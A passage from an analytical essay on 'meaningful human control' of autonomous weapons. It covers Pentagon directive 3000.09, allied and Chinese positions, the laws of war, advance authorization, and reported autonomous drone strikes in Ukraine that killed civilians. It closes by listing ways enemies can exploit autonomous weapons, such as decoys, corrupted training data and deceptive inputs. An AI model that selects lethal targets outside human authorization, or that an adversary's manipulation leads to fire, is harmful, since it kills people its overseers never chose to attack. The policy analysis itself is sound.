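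The accounts are more helpful for setting a maximum time that a weapon may keep operating after someone last checked the area. For the munition, 24 minutes would be a natural starting point for debate. The right maximum is much longer on an empty ocean, and over a city it may be shorter than the time the weapon takes to fly there.

### What the American directive requires

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term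 because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. In practice, a weapon can meet the American standard at any of the three levels, from each shot to the conditions of use.

The directive bans nothing. Horowitz, who by 2023 was running the Pentagon office that handled the revision, confirmed this to reporters and called the new version "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive constrains weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to review them before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering carry out the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that it accounts for risks to anything that isn't a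 target. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, tests must by then have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and operators must find its screens readily understandable.

An approved weapon must go through the approval process again if its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process for urgent military need, but a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

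It is unclear how often the department has used the review. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that apparently meant no weapon had yet needed it, and noted that later statements were vaguer. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or the department had waived the review for some. Just Security interprets the policy as not currently authorizing any offensive fully autonomous weapon and knows of no reports that one is deployed, but adds that the department has never said so directly.

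Some weapons need no senior review. The Phalanx fits almost exactly the directive's exemption for supervised defense of bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Naval mines need no review because the directive doesn't cover mines. The six-hour munition would need both reviews because it searches for targets rather than defending a base or ship.

The patrol boat may not need the review that the radar-hunting munition must pass if the Navy describes its gun as self-defense. The looser exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels could then cover it. That exemption allows only materiel as a target, and a rival's uncrewed boat counts as materiel. Something similar may be on its way, because Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

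The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon could close this gap. It requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When a ship's gun is defending against missiles, one mistaken burst may be tolerable if someone can prevent the next. In the strait, even the first shot is unacceptable damage, so the operator would need to be able to stop it. A boat that fires on its own when its link is jammed would therefore not qualify for the exemption. The directive doesn't spell this out, so this result depends on Pentagon officials reading the definition this way.

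The directive's definition of "unintended engagements", which it is meant to prevent, is less helpful. It describes them as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. If the boat sinks a rival that was only bluffing, the engagement was arguably intended, because commanders meant the weapon to fire on boats that ignored warnings.

The directive also relies on a separate plan for responsible AI, which is behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions for this work, and the council that coordinates it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These figures cover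 the department's use of AI in general, so they don't show that any particular weapon went untested.

Some senators want to define the vague phrase in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill, approved on June 10, would require that people can supervise these weapons, intervene, and take manual control through fail-safes, and that the systems keep records of how they selected targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would help supply the missing record of false alarms that people caught. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work, in a year when the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The less detailed House version tells the Pentagon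 to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, the Arms Control Association reports.

If the Senate's wording became law, it would be stricter than the directive, which permits unsupervised weapons once the senior officials approve. But a boat can "allow for" supervision and still lose its communications link, and the summary of the bill does not specify what the weapon should do then.

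### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. Three months after that deadline, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one publicly available.

The update is probably late, though the Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing the revision. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain its reasons, but the committees need not publish the notice. NSPM-11 also has a classified annex.

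The memorandum gives some hints about the direction of the update. It says the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the paragraph ordering the update does not mention human judgment. Elsewhere, the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition fits a drone that a supervisor can recall after it has picked the wrong road, but it fits a first shot badly because the correction would come after the shot. The update must also follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as well as testing for reliability.

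In a letter to the Pentagon, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how it would protect troops, allies and civilians under a rapid revision. A statement from his office warns that the update might shorten tests, reduce safeguards or curtail human judgment, though there was no draft to criticize. CSIS notes that the directive now has a fixed yearly review for the first time. Weapons take years to build, so a yearly review could change the standard before engineers finish designing to it, but it could also catch a bad rule sooner.

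In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, the Pentagon acknowledges that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines. According to NDTV, the doctrine doesn't supply them.

### British, NATO, Australian and Chinese wording

America's allies use similar-sounding phrases, which an officer compares in an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional debate site. British rules from November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", while an earlier British policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

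The British paper is the most informative about what would count as meaningful human control. Under it, human involvement could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British patrol boat that fired by a preset rule might therefore meet the British standard but would fail Article 36's, even though both standards use the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's wording specifies who should answer for a decision but not how close that person must be to it.

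Australia has not chosen any of these standards in its published doctrine. Its defense AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, respect for values-based principles and proportionate controls, but the article on The Cove objects that this doesn't tell an officer what to do. The article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's software, with 30 of those seconds given to a legal officer. The commander has to ask whether the strike falls under the ally's standard or Australia's. The article argues that in practice Australians follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. It proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The questions are good, but the officer would have an average of only six seconds to ask and answer each one.

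Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025, according to The Cove. The statement aimed to start treaty negotiations based on the group's draft text, which uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so signing the statement did not commit a state to any particular account of what control involves. A year later, the American and Russian delegations succeeded in removing from the draft a requirement that a person verify targets selected by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites The Washington Post. That clause would have come close to requiring human control over each shot.

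China supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. In papers to the same group in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention through the whole process, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that go beyond human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five features to be unacceptable. The contact mine has most of them, but it doesn't learn. An off switch would exempt the patrol boat. Nearly any weapon that an army would want would also be exempt, since commanders have their own reasons to avoid machines that they can't stop. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control, but doesn't specify how much control is required.

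### What the laws of war already require

These policies all rest on the same body of law, whose main text on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its basic rules as binding custom. Three duties matter most here.

Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack that commanders expect to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Courts and military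 lawyers judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

Lawyers disagree about whether these duties already require human control. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued that they do. He reasoned that the law applies to people, and that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes a judgment that someone has to make and justify, which a machine's calculation is not. Asaro concluded that a commander who leaves the weighing to a machine has failed to do what the law requires, even if the machine hits the right target. The Red Cross takes the related view that the legal duties belong to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, who can't transfer them to a weapon.

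Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, replied in 2013 that critics were confusing a weapon with the way people use it. He argued that a machine that can't recognize civilians would still be lawful in a stretch of desert or ocean where there are none. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly says that the law binds people, so a weapon need not make legal judgments as long as the people who use it have made theirs. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, the American government added that automatic targeting could sometimes spare civilians by being more accurate. Even if that is true, greater accuracy doesn't ensure human control, because a weapon may kill fewer civilians while nobody decides whom it attacks.

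Both sides therefore agree that a person must make the legal judgment. They disagree about how general that judgment may be and how long before the attack it may be made. An officer who can see a radar on a screen can compare the likely civilian harm with the value of destroying it. With the six-hour munition, the officer has to make this comparison without knowing where the radars are or who or what is near them. Schmitt's desert is the easy case because the answer is the same everywhere in it. In a town, the answer changes from street to street, so an average across the streets isn't a judgment about any actual attack.

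The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet with autonomous weapons than the other duties are, because nothing can "become apparent" if nobody is watching. A supporter of human control infers that someone must keep watching. An opponent can answer that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that watching isn't feasible when the enemy is jamming the link. This answer works when the jamming is a surprise, but it is weaker when a commander launched the weapon into a jammed area knowing that nobody could stop it, because the choice to launch was part of planning the attack. Existing law probably does require a good deal of human control over the conditions of use and over most attacks as a whole. It doesn't clearly require a person to approve each shot, and states have long used mines and automatic guns without treating every unapproved shot as a violation.

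The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution do little to restrict the first shot in the strait. The other boat is a military object and no civilian is in danger, so a boat that opened fire would probably satisfy all three. A weapon that always met these duties could still start an unlawful war, because whether it may fire at all depends on the law of self-defense between states and on rules of engagement, in particular on hostile intent.

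### The objection that the term is too vague

One objection to "meaningful human control" is that engineers need requirements they can test, and "meaningful" isn't testable. Two teams could build opposite systems, one that waits for approval and one that fires by a preset rule, and both could claim the label. Governments have already done much the same with their policies. The vagueness may even do harm, because states could sign a treaty and discover only after an incident that they understand it in incompatible ways.

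Defenders of the term "meaningful human control" answer that law is full of vague words. Proportionality depends on what is "excessive" and precaution on what is "feasible", yet armies train people to apply both. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague. Just Security points out that neither phrase has an agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that theirs was vague on purpose. A general phrase can set the aim, while detailed rules specify how to meet it for each kind of weapon.

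Such rules might allow the patrol boat to fire only at uncrewed vessels on an agreed list. The boat would have to give its operator at least 35 seconds' warning before a shot and hold fire if the link fails. In drills, operators would have to reject at least 19 of every 20 planted false threats. An engineer can build to the first three requirements, and a navy can measure the fourth. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify these numbers, so they have to be set separately, just as the required strength of a "safe" bridge does.

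The reply works only if someone writes the detailed rules, and so far few have. The article on The Cove proposes that Australia publish a grid that sets the standard for each of five phases of targeting, at three speeds, for three roles that AI might play, but it leaves all 45 boxes for others to fill in.

Much of the trouble comes from using "meaningful human control" for control over a shot, over an attack and over the conditions of use. A treaty or directive that specified which of these it required would rule out one of the two opposite designs. It still wouldn't specify how much a navy operator must know about another country's boat before concluding that it is about to attack. Engineers can't get that threshold from a better definition, because no one has measured how well people or machines make that judgment.

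## Authority given before the encounter

Advance authorization is permission to engage that a commander gives before an encounter and limits by target type, area, time or conditions. An officer who can't judge another boat in 42 seconds might do better to decide a week earlier what the patrol boat may fire at. The commander then has time to make the judgment, and the machine can apply it as fast as the encounter requires.

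*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) makes the strongest case for this arrangement. It describes a pilot launching a future missile where jamming has cut all communications, after a commander has authorized the use of force. The missile then turns on its seeker, finds an enemy aircraft by computer vision and flies into it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz compares this with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and argues that the only difference is a smarter seeker. In a harder example, a commander sends uncrewed jets into a war zone to hunt enemy bombers and the jets launch their own missiles, but the commander would still be accountable.

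Supporters of giving authority in advance can also argue that the earlier decision may be better. Staff who set limits for the following week are rested and can consult lawyers and intelligence reports, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had to decide in the middle of a gunboat battle. Armed forces also routinely give authority in advance through rules of engagement.

But those rules go to people, who fill in what an order leaves out. A lieutenant with orders to fire on any boat that ignores three warnings will probably hold fire if the crew is waving a white shirt, even if the order makes no exception for surrender. A machine applies the order as written, or as its training shaped it, so its commander has to anticipate such exceptions beforehand.

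### How a commander sets the limits

The central limit is the target profile, the description that a weapon's sensor readings must match before it fires. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* lists heat, movement, shape and speed as typical features. On a Phalanx gun, the profile is a few numbers that a sailor could write down. When a drone uses a trained neural network, its commander knows the profile only through the network's training images and test results.

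On warships with the Aegis combat system, a crew can build up a profile using what Paul Scharre, in the 2018 book *Army of None*, describes as "doctrine statements", rules prepared in advance and switched on when needed. Most leave the launch to a person, but one setting lets the ship fire by itself at anything that fits the rule. A simplified rule might cover, for the next hour, anything that approaches from the northeast, below 50 meters and faster than 200 meters per second, on a path that passes within 2 km of the ship.

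Each part of that rule protects certain aircraft. The height limit excludes airliners, the speed limit excludes helicopters, and the time limit ends the permission before the next flight is due. The bearing excludes friendly jets, but only as long as they return from the south.

Patriot crews can also enter safe corridors for friendly aircraft and zones in which an aircraft's presence counts toward classifying it as hostile. A higher headquarters sets one of three general permissions. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a specific order. Changing the permission from "tight" to "free" can therefore make aircraft with broken transponders permitted targets.

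For advance authorization to work as control, four things have to be true:

1. The commander can foresee the kinds of situation the weapon will meet.
2. The target profile matches only lawful targets.
3. Nothing important changes between the authorization and the shot.
4. The commander can withdraw the authority.

If all four hold, the machine fires only shots that the commander could lawfully have ordered on the spot. How well they hold depends mostly on the mission.

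### An hour of ship defense

Suppose the crew of a frigate under missile attack switches its Phalanx gun to automatic for an hour. Horowitz uses the Phalanx as the model case. A person normally controls the gun directly, and an operator turns on the automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. A commander has authorized the defense of the ship, and the operator decides when to switch to automatic.

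The crew can foresee the situation in which the gun will fire because they are already in it. The gun's checks on speed and path pick out little besides missiles, and little can change in the seconds between detection and firing. A sailor a few steps from the switch can withdraw the gun's authority to fire.

Accidents have still happened, including two during exercises. In October 1989, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage and hit another American ship, killing an officer. The gun had remained authorized to fire for a few seconds longer than necessary. In 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing the target. The aircraft was near the target and matched the target profile closely enough for the gun to engage it. Both airmen ejected.

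Authorizing the gun to fire for only an hour limits the harm. If ten objects that it could misidentify as targets appear in that hour, and it wrongly fires at one in 10,000 of them, a navy would expect one mistake in 1,000 such hours.

Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see an autonomous weapon working without loss of accountability. Ships and aircraft are easier to specify as targets than individual people, and an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test.

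### A day of searching a front line

A front line is much more cluttered than the air around a frigate. Suppose a commander sends 40 drones, one after another, to search a strip ten kilometers deep for enemy vehicles. The commander can predict roughly what will be there, but not which vehicles will be on which road at noon.

Defining the target profile is the main difficulty. Software can learn to recognize tanks and howitzers because they look distinctive, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. But both armies in Ukraine also move troops in ordinary civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly classify as military without seeing soldiers get in. A commander can restrict the drones to armor and miss much of the military traffic, or add vans to the profile. If 30 of every 100 vans near the front carry civilians, drones that recognize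 vans perfectly will hit civilians in three of every ten strikes on vans. Better software won't reduce that figure, because every van matches the profile.

Circumstances on the ground can also change in legally decisive ways. In 2026 Ukraine took a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots, and the Russian soldiers there surrendered, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The Decoder cautions that uncrewed does not mean autonomous. A drone searching on its own for armed men at that position would have needed to recognize that they had surrendered.

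Nobody can recall a drone that has no radio, so its authority to fire lasts until its battery runs out. This is a real limit for a small electric drone. The commander can also stop sending more drones.

### Three cases from Ukraine

Reports from the war describe weapons of this kind in use, though each account has gaps.

Russia's V2U has the longest record. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025. By mid-May, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected captured examples, Russia was using 30 to 50 a day. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes a statement from Ukraine's military intelligence that describes autonomous search and selection of targets as the V2U's key feature.

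*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. It reports that the V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could fly them, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communications. An operator could not have flown the later drones without a communications link, but a drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need one either. The onboard computer is stronger evidence that the V2U selects targets, because it reportedly runs a neural network trained to detect objects in camera images.

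Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 after apparently detecting vehicles beside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. They first flew in a circle, using colors painted on their wings to track one another. Bondar treats the attack as evidence that the drones left a planned mission and chose targets as a group, but an operator may have redirected them, since V2Us captured in the following two months still had modems.

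Long War Journal suggests two explanations for why the drones, if they did choose their targets, chose civilian vehicles. The software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, which would be an error in applying the authority it was given. Or its developers may have included civilian vehicles in the target profile because Ukrainian troops use them, which would mean the authority itself was too broad.

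The evidence for the Ukrainian case is much weaker. According to a report that emerged on June 10, 2026, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications link near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to one man, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, although officials at a press conference said the government was discussing looser rules with defense companies.

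In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe writes that it is unclear whether the quadcopters selected their targets, because someone had reportedly programmed them beforehand. The account is plausible, since the necessary parts existed in 2024, but one witness with a stake in the claim, speaking two years later, is weak evidence for a historic first.

Investigators have more evidence in Zaporizhzhia. On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian drones flew toward a gas station in the city, 14 km from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane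 tanks.

Ukrainian officials said the drones had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. They also said the fatal drone carried an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, whose contents included terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects engineers had trained it to attack. The code is evidence about target selection, which a missing antenna alone can't establish.

All of this comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which verifies the hardware but not what the software did.

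How much the machine chose is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that operators sent the drone to an area without giving it a target, while McAuliffe calls it partly autonomous because people chose the general location. The software selected the target if the target was the tank, but if it was the gas station, people selected it and the software only picked the point of impact.

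Either way, the drone failed to get around a building, as a badly flown piloted drone might, so bad target selection by the software didn't directly cause these deaths. The more serious fault was in the authorization, which had failed the second condition before launch. Somebody apparently sent explosives to a gas station beside people's homes and trained the software to look for propane tanks. Such a station is normally a civilian object unless it supplies an army.

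### Whether anyone has fielded these weapons

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets or to retrain them for new surroundings. In August 2026, Semafor reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believed the Zaporizhzhia attack was the first time Russia had killed people without a human in the loop. The V2U lost its modem between those dates, so some of the disagreement reflects a change in the weapons.

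Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Just Security notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. CSIS says no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, by which it means a machine that receives only a goal, then plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires much less, and the Harpy arguably met it three decades ago by homing in on radars. Newer drones differ because they select targets by camera, and those targets often look like civilian objects.

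"Fielded" is vague too. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that picked targets without a pilot, but it is not in mass production, and nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance can mean navigation alone, so the drones used in the December attack may not have selected targets. Russia has probably used weapons in combat that meet the Pentagon's definition, but the public evidence doesn't establish how often they chose the target.

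### A month of patrol in peacetime

Suppose a navy sends 200 armed, uncrewed boats to patrol disputed waters for 30 days. There is no war, and each boat is allowed to fire on its own if a contact appears to be attacking.

Over a month the boats will meet fishing crews, smugglers, a yacht with a dead engine, someone rushing to help the yacht, and another country's coast guard. No staff will anticipate every encounter. The profile works less well here than in either of the other missions, because it would have to describe hostile intent, which no sensor measures. The politics can also change at any time. The rival may announce an exercise, or the two governments may agree to pull back.

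Withdrawing the authority then requires a working link, unless the authority expires by itself. Suppose jamming has cut off all 200 boats when the governments reach their agreement, and each boat meets one ambiguous contact every two hours. If the authority expires every six hours, it has three hours left on average, and the boats will meet about 300 contacts under orders their government no longer wants. If it lasts the full 30 days, it has 15 days left on average, and the boats will meet about 36,000.

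Even with perfect communications, the number of encounters is a problem. At one encounter per boat every two hours, 200 boats have 72,000 encounters in 30 days. If a boat wrongly opens fire in one encounter out of 10,000, the navy should expect about seven wrongful first shots in that time, the first after a little over four days on average.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change | Expected wrongful first shots in 30 days |
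|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| One ambiguous contact every 12 hours | 1.2 |
| One error in 100,000 | 0.7 |
| One error in 1,000 | 72 |
| An opponent stages 1 percent of encounters, and the boats fire wrongly in one in 100 of those | 14.3 |
| The navy withdraws all firing authority after the first wrongful shot | Just under 1 |

The estimate of seven mistakes would be too low if a rival that wanted an incident watched how the boats react and looked for whatever confuses them, since random traffic doesn't do this. The estimate may also be too high, because a government would probably step in after the first mistake, although by then another country's boat would already have sunk.

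Unlike the other assumptions, independence doesn't affect the average of 7.2 wrongful shots a month, but it does affect how they are spread across months. If errors are independent, the chance of a month without any wrongful shot is about one in 1,300. But all the boats run the same software, so they share its faults. Suppose one fault causes every error, and the conditions that trigger it, such as low sun on a certain kind of fishing net, occur in one month out of ten. The boats would then make no mistakes in nine months out of ten and fire wrongly 72 times in the other. A clean trial month would be strong evidence that the fleet is safe if errors were independent, but with this shared fault an unsafe fleet would pass the trial nine times out of ten.

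The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and it would be hard to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is no higher, testers would need about 30,000 realistic encounters without an error. A simulator could run that many in an afternoon, but only in situations its designers had thought of.

The fleet could cause more wrongful shots than crewed ships even if its boats made mistakes less often. Suppose officers wrongly fire in one ambiguous encounter out of 1,000, ten times as often as the boats. A navy with crews for only ten ships would have 3,600 such encounters in the month and expect between three and four wrongful shots. The boats would cause twice as many because there are 20 times as many of them.

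None of this defeats Horowitz's main examples, because they take place in combat, where a commander can name a class of aircraft that is lawful to attack on sight. Writing a peacetime order a week before the encounter doesn't make any class of aircraft lawful to attack on sight.

### Who answers for a shot nobody foresaw

If one of the boats sank a dinghy full of migrants speeding toward it for help, nobody would have ordered that shot or foreseen the situation. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as possibly responsible. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds the operator who switched the weapon on and the authority that certified it.

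In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that no one can fairly take responsibility for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers can't control what a learning machine does later, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

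Horowitz holds the commander who authorized the mission responsible. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander for an outcome that nobody could predict. But a commander who does not foresee a particular wrongful shot can still foresee that there will be some. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly compared weapons in 2016 with bridges, which engineers build to an accepted risk of failure. Nobody foresaw the dinghy, but whoever approved 72,000 encounters at one error in 10,000 had approved about seven wrongful shots. If the boats failed more often than the tests had indicated, responsibility may shift to the builders and testers, unless the commander sent the boats into waters unlike those in the tests.

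This reply holds only if somebody knows the weapon's error rate. Homeland Security News Wire warns that certification loses much of its value if a weapon continues to learn after approval, since the machine that fires is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. A navy can avoid this by freezing the software during a patrol, but international rules may not require it to. The American and Russian diplomats who cut target verification from the United Nations draft also cut a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story relayed by Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

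The law can hold a state responsible more easily than an individual. A state answers for what its armed forces do, whether or not any officer was at fault. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who honestly expected the boats to fire only at attackers would probably not be guilty of a war crime. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't help much in prosecuting the commander, because it covers crimes by subordinates and a boat can't commit a crime.

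The dinghy case could therefore end with the state paying compensation and no individual guilty of a crime. The same thing happened in 1988, when people made every decision, so the problem isn't peculiar to machines. Military discipline can cover failures that criminal law doesn't. The Navy held the Gettysburg's captain responsible partly for not knowing how unreliable the ship's equipment was, and it could apply the same standard to an officer who authorizes 200 boats. CSIS notes that the June 2026 presidential memorandum places accountability at every level of command. Unless the order for a patrol also names the officer who accepted the error rate, each level will be able to blame another.

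Someone also has to be able to reconstruct what happened. According to Small Wars Journal, a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the computer was not encrypted, and future designers can encrypt theirs. A patrol boat usually survives after it fires, so its owners can keep a full record, but a foreign government would have to trust them to hand it over.

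In one respect, the Zaporizhzhia deaths are an easier case than the dinghy. If the Ukrainian account is right, the people who sent the drone chose a gas station near an apartment building and knew that the drone would search for something to explode. They didn't foresee the wall, but they had strong reason to expect that someone nearby might die.

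## Does speed force people out of the decision?

A navy that lets 200 boats fire on their own accepts that some of them may sink the wrong vessel. The usual reason for accepting this is that people are too slow. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In combat, the side that decides faster wins.
2. A person is the slowest step in an engagement.
3. Rivals will remove that step.
4. A side that keeps it will lose to them.
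5. Therefore people must leave the decision to fire.

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes one of the clearest recent arguments that speed forces people out of the decision. It argues that AI can cut the time spent on the observing and orienting steps of Boyd's cycle almost to nothing, but that a person at the "decide" step limits the speed of the whole cycle. An adversary that lets the machine complete the cycle alone would therefore be orders of magnitude faster. The article applies this argument only to "a specific class of decisions" and argues that people should keep making most of the others.

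The article's best evidence comes from cyber defense. In 2021 attackers took about a year, on average, to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw, and in 2026 they take less than a day. A defender who waits for someone to review every repair may fix the flaw too late. But engineers can usually reverse a bad repair, and the author concedes that lethal decisions raise questions "we are not ready to answer".

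The Pentagon made speed official policy in January 2026. Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely what an AI system does matches what people want from it.) Air University reported that Hegseth also said "Speed dominates" in a speech that month.

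The speed the memorandum calls for is mostly in buying and updating software, and an army could install a new model every month while still having a person approve each shot. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Two companion memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarizes, reorganize a data platform and the department's innovation offices. One project in the strategy would develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but the public text contains no order to take people out of firing decisions.

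Officers also disagree about the argument. In *The End of the Loop*, an article in a national security law journal, US Army major DiNapoli (2026) argues for keeping meaningful human control. The introduction to *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

### Whether the faster side wins

Boyd's main example was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters usually beat Soviet-built MiG-15s that could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd attributed this partly to the F-86's better view and quicker controls, which let its pilot change maneuvers sooner. American pilots were also better trained on average, so speed doesn't fully explain their success. Boyd gave the most weight to orienting, and a pilot who misreads the situation will only make a mistake sooner by acting quickly.

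Speed is most valuable against a target that will strike or escape within minutes. Many targets, such as bridges, fuel depots and headquarters buildings, will do neither. The school in Minab was also a fixed building, so spending another hour on the photographs would not have let a target escape.

Firing without waiting for approval can also do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that in 100 tense encounters in the strait, it would save the navy's uncrewed patrol boat five times and sink a harmless vessel once. The faster policy is better only if a wrongful sinking is less harmful than losing five uncrewed boats. If the harmless vessel has a crew, or belongs to a country that will retaliate, sinking it is far worse.

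An enemy can exploit a machine's speed, too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists corrupted training data, deceptive inputs, electronic attack and behavioral manipulation as ways to use an opponent's reliance on autonomy against it. If a gun always fires within a second at anything that fits its target profile, an enemy can make it waste ammunition on decoys or trick it into shooting at a civilian ferry. A person who takes 30 seconds to decide might notice that the same contact has appeared and vanished six times.

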